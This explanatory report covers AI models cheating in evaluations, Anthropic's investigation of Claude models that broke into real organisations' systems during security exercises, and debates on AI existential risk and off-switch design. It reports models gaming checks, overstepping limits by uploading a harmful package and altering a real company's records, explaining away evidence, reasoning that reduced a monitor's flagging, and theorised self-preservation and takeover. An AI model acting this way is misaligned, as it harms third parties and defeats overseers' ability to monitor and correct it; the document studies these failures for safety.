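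According to Gray Swan, models often pick up the habit of cheating in training, where a system rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. On this account, training gives the check more weight than its purpose. But the rate of cheating alone isn't enough to tell whether a model recognised that it was cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security exercises with explicit rules, and all five tried to cheat (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). The Decoder reports rates between 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which led AISI to suggest that training methods matter a great deal.

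When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the rules allowed it, and they may have believed this, in which case they had failed to recognise a limit. But in other cases, a model asked in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, which was the relevant question, and then took the action anyway.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that agents sometimes break instructions against cheating while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. In these cases, the agents almost certainly give the instructions too little weight.

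Thaman (2026, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*) tested 13 models and found that they wrote justifications in 72% of the cases where they cheated. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present a shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. The figure shows that the models usually did some reasoning when they cheated, but a justification could be either an honest mistake or an excuse.

Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. This doesn't settle whether the model had already recognised that copying was forbidden. It might learn this from the reminder, or the reminder might give more prominence to something already in its instructions.

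### When test exercises reached real systems

A better way to separate the two kinds of failure is to change the evidence in front of a model and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this after four incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

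In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models had acted on a false belief that everything they reached was part of the exercise. If so, they had only failed to recognise a fact. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this account and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, by being willing to risk harm to complete their task.

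In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed each result that the model had received during the exercise, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model had described only about 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and hadn't addressed the question in the rest.

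This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model only mentioned the matter when it came up. The original was also told it was in a simulation, which was a fair reason to discount some realistic details. Still, the gap is very large, and the copies' answers show that the model could recognise the evidence.

Anthropic then added clearer signs that the systems were real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It abandoned that plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

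Mythos 5 responded to certainty about harm but gave very little weight to a risk of it. A person who thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that an exercise was damaging a stranger's property would normally stop and check. When Mythos 5 acknowledged a chance like that, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or cut back in only 7% of these cases, and in 56% it went back to claiming there was no risk.

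The model's choice of plan also seems to have affected what it recognised later. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By about its 250th action, the figure had fallen to around 15%, although it kept receiving evidence that the systems were real. Someone who saw only the later answers might conclude that the model had never noticed the danger.

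Anthropic also tried adding a message saying that only the systems named in the task were part of the exercise. When the message came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the message came three steps earlier, the model stopped in 40%. The rule was equally relevant in both cases but more salient when it was the latest thing in the text.

### A missing question about permission

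Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and wrote in its reasoning that the company's website was real. It then attacked the site and changed some of the company's records, apparently because it wrongly assumed the company was taking part in the exercise.

Adding a business registration record, which made the company look even more real, barely changed how often the model continued in reruns. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced the share of reruns in which it continued from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the reruns where it still continued, it only read pages. A firmer message from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model mostly respected the lack of permission once a message pointed it out, so continuing without such a message looks mainly like a failure to recognise this.

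Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission without prompting in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it usually said yes, but when asked who had given it, it always admitted that it had none. The models that recommended walking to the car wash also corrected themselves after a follow-up question. But Opus 4.7 was about to alter strangers' records, and the possibility that they hadn't agreed should have been enough to make it ask.

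An unreleased research model came closest to acting on what it had noticed. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. After breaking into one outside system, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time, so its main difficulty was reaching the right conclusion. Pressure to finish seems to have added to this difficulty. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, and it always did so soon after its original target became unavailable.

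These diagnoses rely partly on what the models wrote, which can mislead. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about half. The model's repeated statements that nothing was real had evidently made the monitor flag fewer actions.

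Anthropic didn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning. Training on impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure, helped reduce it. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

Newer models also did better in a simulated exercise based on the incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The exercise therefore can't show whether they would have held back from a real target or called that a simulation too.

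## Does the argument for AI existential risk depend on treating intelligence as problem-solving?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. The best-known argument that AI poses one concerns a system that gives its task far more weight than the people it might harm, and that people can no longer switch off. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems while trying to finish an exercise had similar priorities, but people could still switch them off. Some philosophers object that the argument works only if intelligence is skill at solving whatever problem someone sets. They think a system clever enough to escape human control would also be clever enough to question its task.

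### The classic argument

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

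What such a system would do depends on its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

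The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom's other main claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, makes agents' behaviour easier to predict. Some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same means, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their present goals. Keeping its present goals is useful to a paperclip maker, for example, because it would make fewer paperclips if someone reprogrammed it to plant trees.

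The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch it once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Stephen Omohundro, who described such tendencies before Bostrom did, imagined a computer whose only goal was to play chess as well as possible. In Müller and Cannon's retelling, the computer works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and that the safest course might be to kill everyone.

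The harm in these stories is unintended. Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food turned to gold too. On the classic argument, superintelligence would make such a mistake irreversible.

### A formula that leaves out the choice of goal

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is also called instrumental intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a similar idea a mathematical form. After surveying psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

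Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. It takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It takes the same history and gives a probability to each thing the agent might observe next and each reward it might receive.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
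- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment in E, and Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

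In one of their examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" on each turn and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. Suppose the rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that a second environment offers the same rewards for repeating the previous choice. Suppose also that each environment has a 10-bit description, which gives it a weight of 1/1024. An agent that always alternates gets a total reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the two together add 1/1024 to its score. Another agent starts by alternating but switches to repeating itself if it gets no reward. It earns 1 in the first environment and misses only the opening 1/2 in the second, so the two together add 1.5/1024 to its score.

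The second agent is more intelligent by this measure because it finds out what its environment rewards. The formula doesn't represent whether alternating is better than repeating. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the reward, so each environment comes with its own goal, and the agent's only constant aim is to collect as much reward as possible. They compare this to training a dog that can't understand an explanation but will work for treats.

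The formula therefore covers some of what this report calls recognising relevance. An agent with a high score has to notice which facts affect its reward, and it often has to discover an unstated goal, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But no agent can raise its score by deciding that a game isn't worth playing. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say this intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

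They chose the weights because they think intelligent agents should prefer simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reasoning. Different weights would change which agents scored highest, but each environment would still supply the goal. No program can calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a usable test.

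### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reduce the classic argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only because they understand "intelligence" differently in each. A system that escaped human control would need general intelligence, by which they mean human-like intelligence, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

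Müller and Cannon explain the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He may be resourceful, but his problem of fighting and staying alive changes little. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They think that calling both problem-solvers hides the general's ability to move between narrower and wider views of the situation.

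Existing game programs resemble the soldier. They play far better than any person but threaten nobody, because their calculations cover only the board. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous only when it takes into account its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology, which requires something like the general's ability. A person with that ability can also see that a game with a small child is meant to be fun for both players, and let the child win.

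Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays Go. According to the classic argument, it can think that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that stabbing someone hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out what is relevant would not also work out that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

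They therefore pose a dilemma. If AlphaGo+++ has only a narrow instrumental intelligence, it will never act outside the game. If it is intelligent enough to do so, it should be able to reconsider whether winning matters. They don't think it helps to say that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, since the orthogonality thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part.

### Two repairs

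Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is a form of relativism on which no goal is better than any other. If so, people may believe they are reflecting on their ultimate goals, but there is nothing for them to get right or wrong, and even a generally intelligent system could not improve its goals by reflecting. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about AI would then have to say that human extinction is bad only by their own standards, and could not discuss the matter with anyone who disagrees. They add that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption.

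The other way to repair the argument is to suppose that a system could have moral insight without moral motivation. It might realise that it ought not to kill anyone but have no motivation to act accordingly. Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brought better motivation as well as better insight, while David Hume thought that a belief could not move anyone to act without a desire. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligent system could lack motivation altogether, and whether such a system would be dangerous.

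That last question concerns a different system from the one in the classic argument. AlphaGo+++ is strongly motivated to win at Go. The repair requires only that its moral beliefs not weaken its other aims. A gambler who knows he should go home but keeps playing shows that people can be in a similar state.

### Can a system reflect on its goals and keep them?

In a reply published the same year, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that people can do. But it would need a standard for judging whether another goal was better. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each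 would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the same goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions a less exotic case, in which an agent whose goals others can inspect adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that they will trade with it.

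In response to the list of thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have, Häggström distinguishes between considering a thought and accepting it. A superintelligent program could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, the claim is false, and a more intelligent system should be better at rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

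Relevance depends on the goal, and this also answers the charge of arbitrariness. The fact that an opponent would suffer if stabbed can be relevant to winning at Go, because the opponent might scream and the police might arrive and turn off the computer. AlphaGo+++ could recognise this and avoid the stabbing for that reason. But its only final goal is to win, so it is not arbitrary for it to treat suffering as an obstacle and not as bad in itself.

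Müller and Cannon's example gives them less support than they suggest. Their general takes a wider view than the soldier and gives up a battle, but does so to win the war, so only the means change. A general could also ask whether the war was just, but skill at running a campaign doesn't guarantee that the general will ask or that the answer will change anything. The adult who lets a child win presumably wanted the child to be happy before the game began. Another adult, who thought children should learn how hard life is, might take an equally wide view and play to win.

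Häggström's reply is strong for a system with one clear final goal. He admits that it is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have such a goal and keep it stable. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the paperclip maximiser couldn't discover that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had never simply been to make paperclips. One can describe any change of mind this way, so we can't use the answer to predict how real systems will behave.

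Müller and Cannon point out that people often reconsider their goals because the goals conflict. Häggström treats this flexibility as a sign that we are confused about what we want. But the AI agents that companies now build are more like confused people than like a paperclip maximiser, since their goals come from many sources. Such an agent may have to decide which goal gives way, and we can't infer its decision from the orthogonality thesis.

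Müller and Cannon's objection is reassuring only if reflection would also lead most systems to goals that leave people alive, and would do so before they had done irreparable harm. Thoughtful people with the same facts reach different conclusions about what matters, and some have used great intelligence to defend the views they started with. Häggström describes a range of possibilities, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. If a system revises its goals until they stop changing, the orthogonality thesis suggests that it could end up with almost any goal. At the opposite extreme, every system would end up with the same goal. In between, systems might settle on one of a limited number of goals, some of them fatal to us.

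### If there are moral facts

The strongest reason to expect all systems to converge on the same goals would be an objectively true morality. Häggström says that its existence wouldn't be enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn what the true morality was, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls these three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order. Without the last condition, AlphaGo+++ could learn that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and disregard this, because it cares about Go.

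People can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it. A historian may know exactly which loans a medieval theologian would have condemned and still take out a mortgage. Some AI agents have generated reasoning about whether an action would be cheating and then taken that action. These cases make it hard to argue that recognising a moral consideration always brings the motivation to act on it, though they don't show what a superintelligent system would do.

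Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because a system might be extremely good at prediction and planning but lack whatever ability that understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning.

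An objectively true morality might not protect us either. If it required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent system that acted on it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has discussed this possibility and suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people. Müller and Cannon accept that an ideal ethics might favour human extinction, but think it would then be odd to call the outcome a "risk". It would still be a risk to the people it would kill.

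Häggström concludes that moral realism reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose someone gives the whole Tall Order a 30% chance of being true and thinks we would be safe if it were. Suppose they also put the risk at 10% if it is false. Their overall estimate should then be 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years was around 10%, but his reply to Müller and Cannon does not establish that figure.

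### Which assumption does the argument need?

Critics who trace the argument to a narrow idea of intelligence often mean cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many described people and machines in the same engineering terms and imagined them as competitors, as in chess. Others defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or its awareness of its own mortality. The review leaves out books, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known statement of the argument.

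These findings show what authors tend to assume, but the argument doesn't need most of those assumptions. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, so the agent in their formula could be a person pressing buttons or something that no computer could imitate. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis could be true of a system so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, provided that people could build it to pursue any given goal.

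The classic argument does need a weaker assumption, that a system could become very good at achieving its goals without this skill determining what the goals are. Someone who rejects cognitivism can accept this. An enactivist, for example, thinks that minds belong to living beings, but could still worry about an engineered organism that outcompeted us for food. A cognitivist, who thinks that reasoning is computation, could reject the assumption if they agreed with Kant about morality and so thought that any computer that reasoned well enough would come to respect people.

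The argument for AI existential risk doesn't depend on treating intelligence as only problem-solving. Even if real intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals, as Müller and Cannon hold, we can restate both premises in terms of competence, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals across many kinds of situation. The first premise becomes that an AI system could be competent enough to escape human control, and the second that such competence could go with almost any goal. The argument then no longer uses "intelligence" in a different sense in each premise.

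The remaining part of Müller and Cannon's objection is a claim about how minds work, that nothing could be that competent without coming to question its goals and improving them. They offer little evidence for this beyond the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals and act on the result. The claim might be true, but capable people have also pursued terrible goals for decades.

The restated argument shows only that a dangerous system is possible, which is a weaker conclusion than its defenders sometimes imply. To estimate how likely such a system is, we need to know what goals training tends to produce and whether people would notice the danger in time.

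### An argument from power

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne avoid defining intelligence. Their first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and their second is that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They consider a period of a few thousand years.

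They then look for ways in which one of the premises could be false, which they call survival stories:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that would.

These work like layers of protection, since any one is enough to prevent disaster. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, all four would fail one time in 16. But if a shared weakness made them hold or fail together, the chance of disaster would be 50%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore stress that the outcome depends on how independent the layers are, as well as how reliable.

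"AI Survival Stories" argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be enough to threaten humanity, so its argument doesn't require superintelligence. It also doesn't rely on strange goals such as making paperclips. It expects conflict because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI systems, which may frustrate whatever those systems are trying to do. Müller and Cannon's idea then supports the paper's third survival story, since powerful systems might reflect and decide to leave us alone. Anyone who finds this plausible should lower their estimate of the risk.

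The argument from power still assumes that AI systems have goals, and that conflict would end badly for us. Rory Svarc, a critic of the argument, points out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power without usually destroying one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but reply that peace between countries depends partly on each being able to hurt the other. People may be unable to hurt a system vastly more powerful than they are.

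Instrumental convergence may also be weaker than Bostrom suggested. Cappelen and colleagues cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that some of the traditional arguments for it fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. A system might want some power, but not enough to justify killing anyone for it.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the argument regains some force if we assume that people constantly replace AI systems with newer models and frustrate most of their aims. The risk then depends on how likely such a system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Nobody has a good way to measure these chances, but if they were 50%, 40% and 25%, this scenario would add 5 percentage points to the risk.

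### Goals learned from people

Random selection is a poor model of how language models get their goals. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, point out that the strong form of the classic argument treats an AI system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for humans. But language models learn by imitating human writing, so they tend to acquire vaguely human goals along with human abilities. The orthogonality thesis may be true in principle and still be a poor guide to the goals these systems have.

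Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about instrumental convergence. In one version of Bostrom's story, an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. Because it can never be completely certain that it has counted them correctly, it eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing this. They also cite Salib's earlier argument that an AI system might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it would have the same difficulty we do in making sure the successor shared its goals.

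They expected reasoning models to be different because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games in ways people found alien. The more a system's behaviour comes from this kind of training, the less we can rely on it having learned decent habits from human writing.

The security incidents of 2026 give some support to this worry. The recklessness that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5 looks more like that of a single-minded optimiser than that of the human imitator Salib and Goldstein describe. But people under pressure to finish a job also explain away inconvenient evidence, and the newer models' better results suggest that the tendency depends on training rather than being inevitable with greater ability.

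Salib and Goldstein argue that human goals would not be enough to make AI safe. People compete for scarce resources, and that competition has led to everything from petty crime to world wars. A very capable system with roughly human goals might also cooperate or fight, depending partly on what it expected from us. This version of the argument does not depend on the orthogonality thesis, since the danger comes from goals much like our own.

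### Machines without goals of their own

Johannes Jaeger and Maarten Boudry object to an assumption that all these versions share, that AI systems have goals they would act on against our wishes. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) complains that AI researchers have reduced intelligence to problem-solving. He lists seven parts of general intelligence and says that algorithms can manage only reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Since he thinks that only living things have intrinsic goals, he concludes that an AI running free of human control is "extremely unlikely". He sees the danger in people using narrow AI in harmful and deceptive ways.

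Jaeger claims that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. The classic argument starts from the same idea, so his claim is no objection to it. In Bostrom's example, somebody tells a machine to make paperclips, and it never questions the instruction. Jaeger's account even helps defend the classic argument against Müller and Cannon, who expect a capable system to reconsider its goal, because he holds that no algorithm can step outside the frame that people have given it. If he is right and an algorithm can still become extremely competent, the result is very close to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

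Jaeger would deny that such a system could become so competent, because it would be helpless wherever nobody had defined the problem. This is the part of his argument that bears on risk, and the evidence counts against it. GPT-6 Astra worked out what counted as winning in games that came without instructions, and the models that do best on problems with hidden constraints show a good deal of what most people would call common sense. AI systems may still be poor at choosing problems, but a system doesn't need that ability to be dangerous once someone has given it a problem.

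He also argues that software can affect the world only through people or through equipment that people supply. That was a fair description, but it is not very reassuring now that people have connected AI agents to email, payment systems and the open internet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so using equipment that people had supplied.

Boudry attacks the idea of a goal more directly. He says we use the word both for an animal's drives, which it can't bargain away and which persist in every situation, along with a deep impulse to preserve itself, and for a program's narrow targets, which depend on the context. He thinks people who fear AI domination picture a unified agent with drives like ours, when many AI products are loose collections of models that start up for a task and then stop.

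Defenders of the argument can reply that instrumental convergence doesn't require drives. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's term "basic drives" for this reason, remarking that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although people with many different aims do it to stay out of trouble. Similarly, a system could resist being switched off without a drive to survive. It would need only a goal, the knowledge that being switched off would get in the way of that goal, and some means of preventing it.

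Boudry's point about narrow targets is harder to answer, because the strength of these reasons depends on how long a goal lasts and how much it covers. An agent with an hour to fix a bug gains little from acquiring money or allies, and it loses nothing if someone deletes it the next day. An agent that runs a company's purchasing for a year has a reason to stay switched on all year and to keep anyone from changing its instructions. The classic argument assumes goals more like the second agent's. Boudry's observation describes many current systems, but it is less reliable as a prediction because companies are building agents for longer and broader tasks.

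He does see danger in some kinds of AI, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild because natural selection might make them harmful. He notes that a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone.

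## What would each view have us do to make AI safe?

If the danger comes from capable systems pursuing the wrong goals, the remedy is to give them the right ones, but it is easy to get a goal wrong. In Russell's retelling, King Midas thought he wanted gold, but his wish turned his food and family to gold, and he starved. Russell also uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water without saying how much.

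Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* that such wishes go wrong because a stated goal doesn't contain information about all the relevant ways in which outcomes can differ. In his example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a powerful machine bring about as many of them as possible. Soares argues that the machine would mass-produce cheap mechanical dolls, because Hibbard's goal covered how many things looked happy but not their size or whether they were worth caring about. Hibbard later accepted the criticism.

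When a goal leaves out a dimension, pursuing that goal tends to push the dimension to an extreme. Suppose the machine has 7 tonnes of material, and only the number of smiling figures matters to its goal. It could make 100 figures at 70 kilograms each or a million at 7 grams each, so it makes them as small as it can.

Patching the goal doesn't help much. If Hibbard requires real people, the machine can drug them, and if he forbids drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Designers also can't be sure they have thought of every way a machine could meet its goal. Soares describes a program that had to evolve an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution its designers had never considered.

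Current language models have learned from human writing that nobody wants the dolls, so Hibbard's machine doesn't represent them well. But they still leave out requirements that their users didn't state, as GPT-6 Sol did when it failed to check whether the owner of a cabin near Asheville could legally rent it out. Soares adds that working out what people meant isn't enough, because a machine must also be built to act on it. For example, people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway.

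### Machines that are unsure what we want

Russell's answer is to stop giving machines a fixed final goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

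Behaviour here includes commands, choices and doing nothing. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats the usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective as a special case. He considers it suitable only where people can specify all the relevant objectives completely and correctly, as they can for a board game.

The machine's uncertainty about what people want is useful only because the machine can learn more. If it had no way of finding out, it could average over the possibilities and act on the average, just like a machine with a fixed goal.

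*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, works out what this means for a machine that someone may want to switch off. In the game, a robot wants whatever is good for a particular person but doesn't know how good its planned action would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

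Suppose the robot is about to throw out some old boxes from her attic. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they hold rubbish, which would make throwing them out worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that they hold family letters, which would make it worth −20. She knows which. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
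- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will let it continue if the boxes hold rubbish and stop it if they hold letters.

Asking is therefore worth 6 more than the next best option. In general, if the person always decides correctly, the gain from asking is

Δ = min(G, L)

G is the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. L is the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the robot asks first, it does better by G than if it switches itself off, and better by L than if it acts at once. The advantage of asking over the better of those two options is therefore the smaller of G and L, here 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person would press it only if the action were bad for her, and the robot's goal is to avoid such actions.

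People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not give the child an off switch. If the owner of the attic decides wrongly a quarter of the time, asking her still has an expected value of 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 2.5. If she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the robot should switch itself off instead of asking.

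The more confident a robot is, the less human error it takes to make acting without asking the better choice. If it estimates a 90% chance that the boxes are rubbish, throwing them out at once is worth 7, and asking first is worth 9 if the person it asks never makes mistakes. If she is wrong more than about 18% of the time, the robot does better to throw out the boxes without asking.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Too much uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone designing a general assistant.

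### When the machine leaves out the harm

Now suppose the robot's model doesn't include the possibility that the boxes contain letters. It treats the boxes as certain to be rubbish, so acting at once and asking are both worth 10. L is 0, and so is the gain from asking. If asking takes any time, or if there is any chance that the owner will refuse by mistake, acting is better by the robot's estimate. It therefore throws out her letters, even though its aim hasn't changed.

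So uncertainty protects people only from harms that the machine has considered. Russell attaches a condition of this kind to his result that a robot built on his principles would on average leave people no worse off. The result depends partly on the "support" of the robot's initial beliefs, meaning the set of possibilities they give some probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model for later work.

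A machine could try to discover what its model leaves out. Soares says that a safe learner would have to identify new dimensions that might be relevant and ask its operators about them. But there are very many such dimensions. He imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. This is the relevance problem, and Dennett's third robot had much the same trouble. Russell's proposal can't work without at least a partial solution to the relevance problem.

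Language models are much better placed than the system Soares imagined, since they have read a lot of text by people who care more about brains than breezes. But Claude Opus 4.7 rarely raised the question of permission before it altered a real company's records. An instruction to ask when unsure would have done little good, because the model was rarely unsure. Anthropic didn't build it on Russell's principles, so the incident doesn't test them, but it shows that a capable model can fail to consider the possibility that should have made it ask.

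Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the off switch. If it had another source, such as her diary, it might do better to disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

Russell adds that human behaviour is hard to interpret. Someone who loses at chess has made a mistake, but a machine built to assume that people always act on their preferences would infer that she wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Russell argues that social media recommendation algorithms already do something similar by making users' clicks more predictable.

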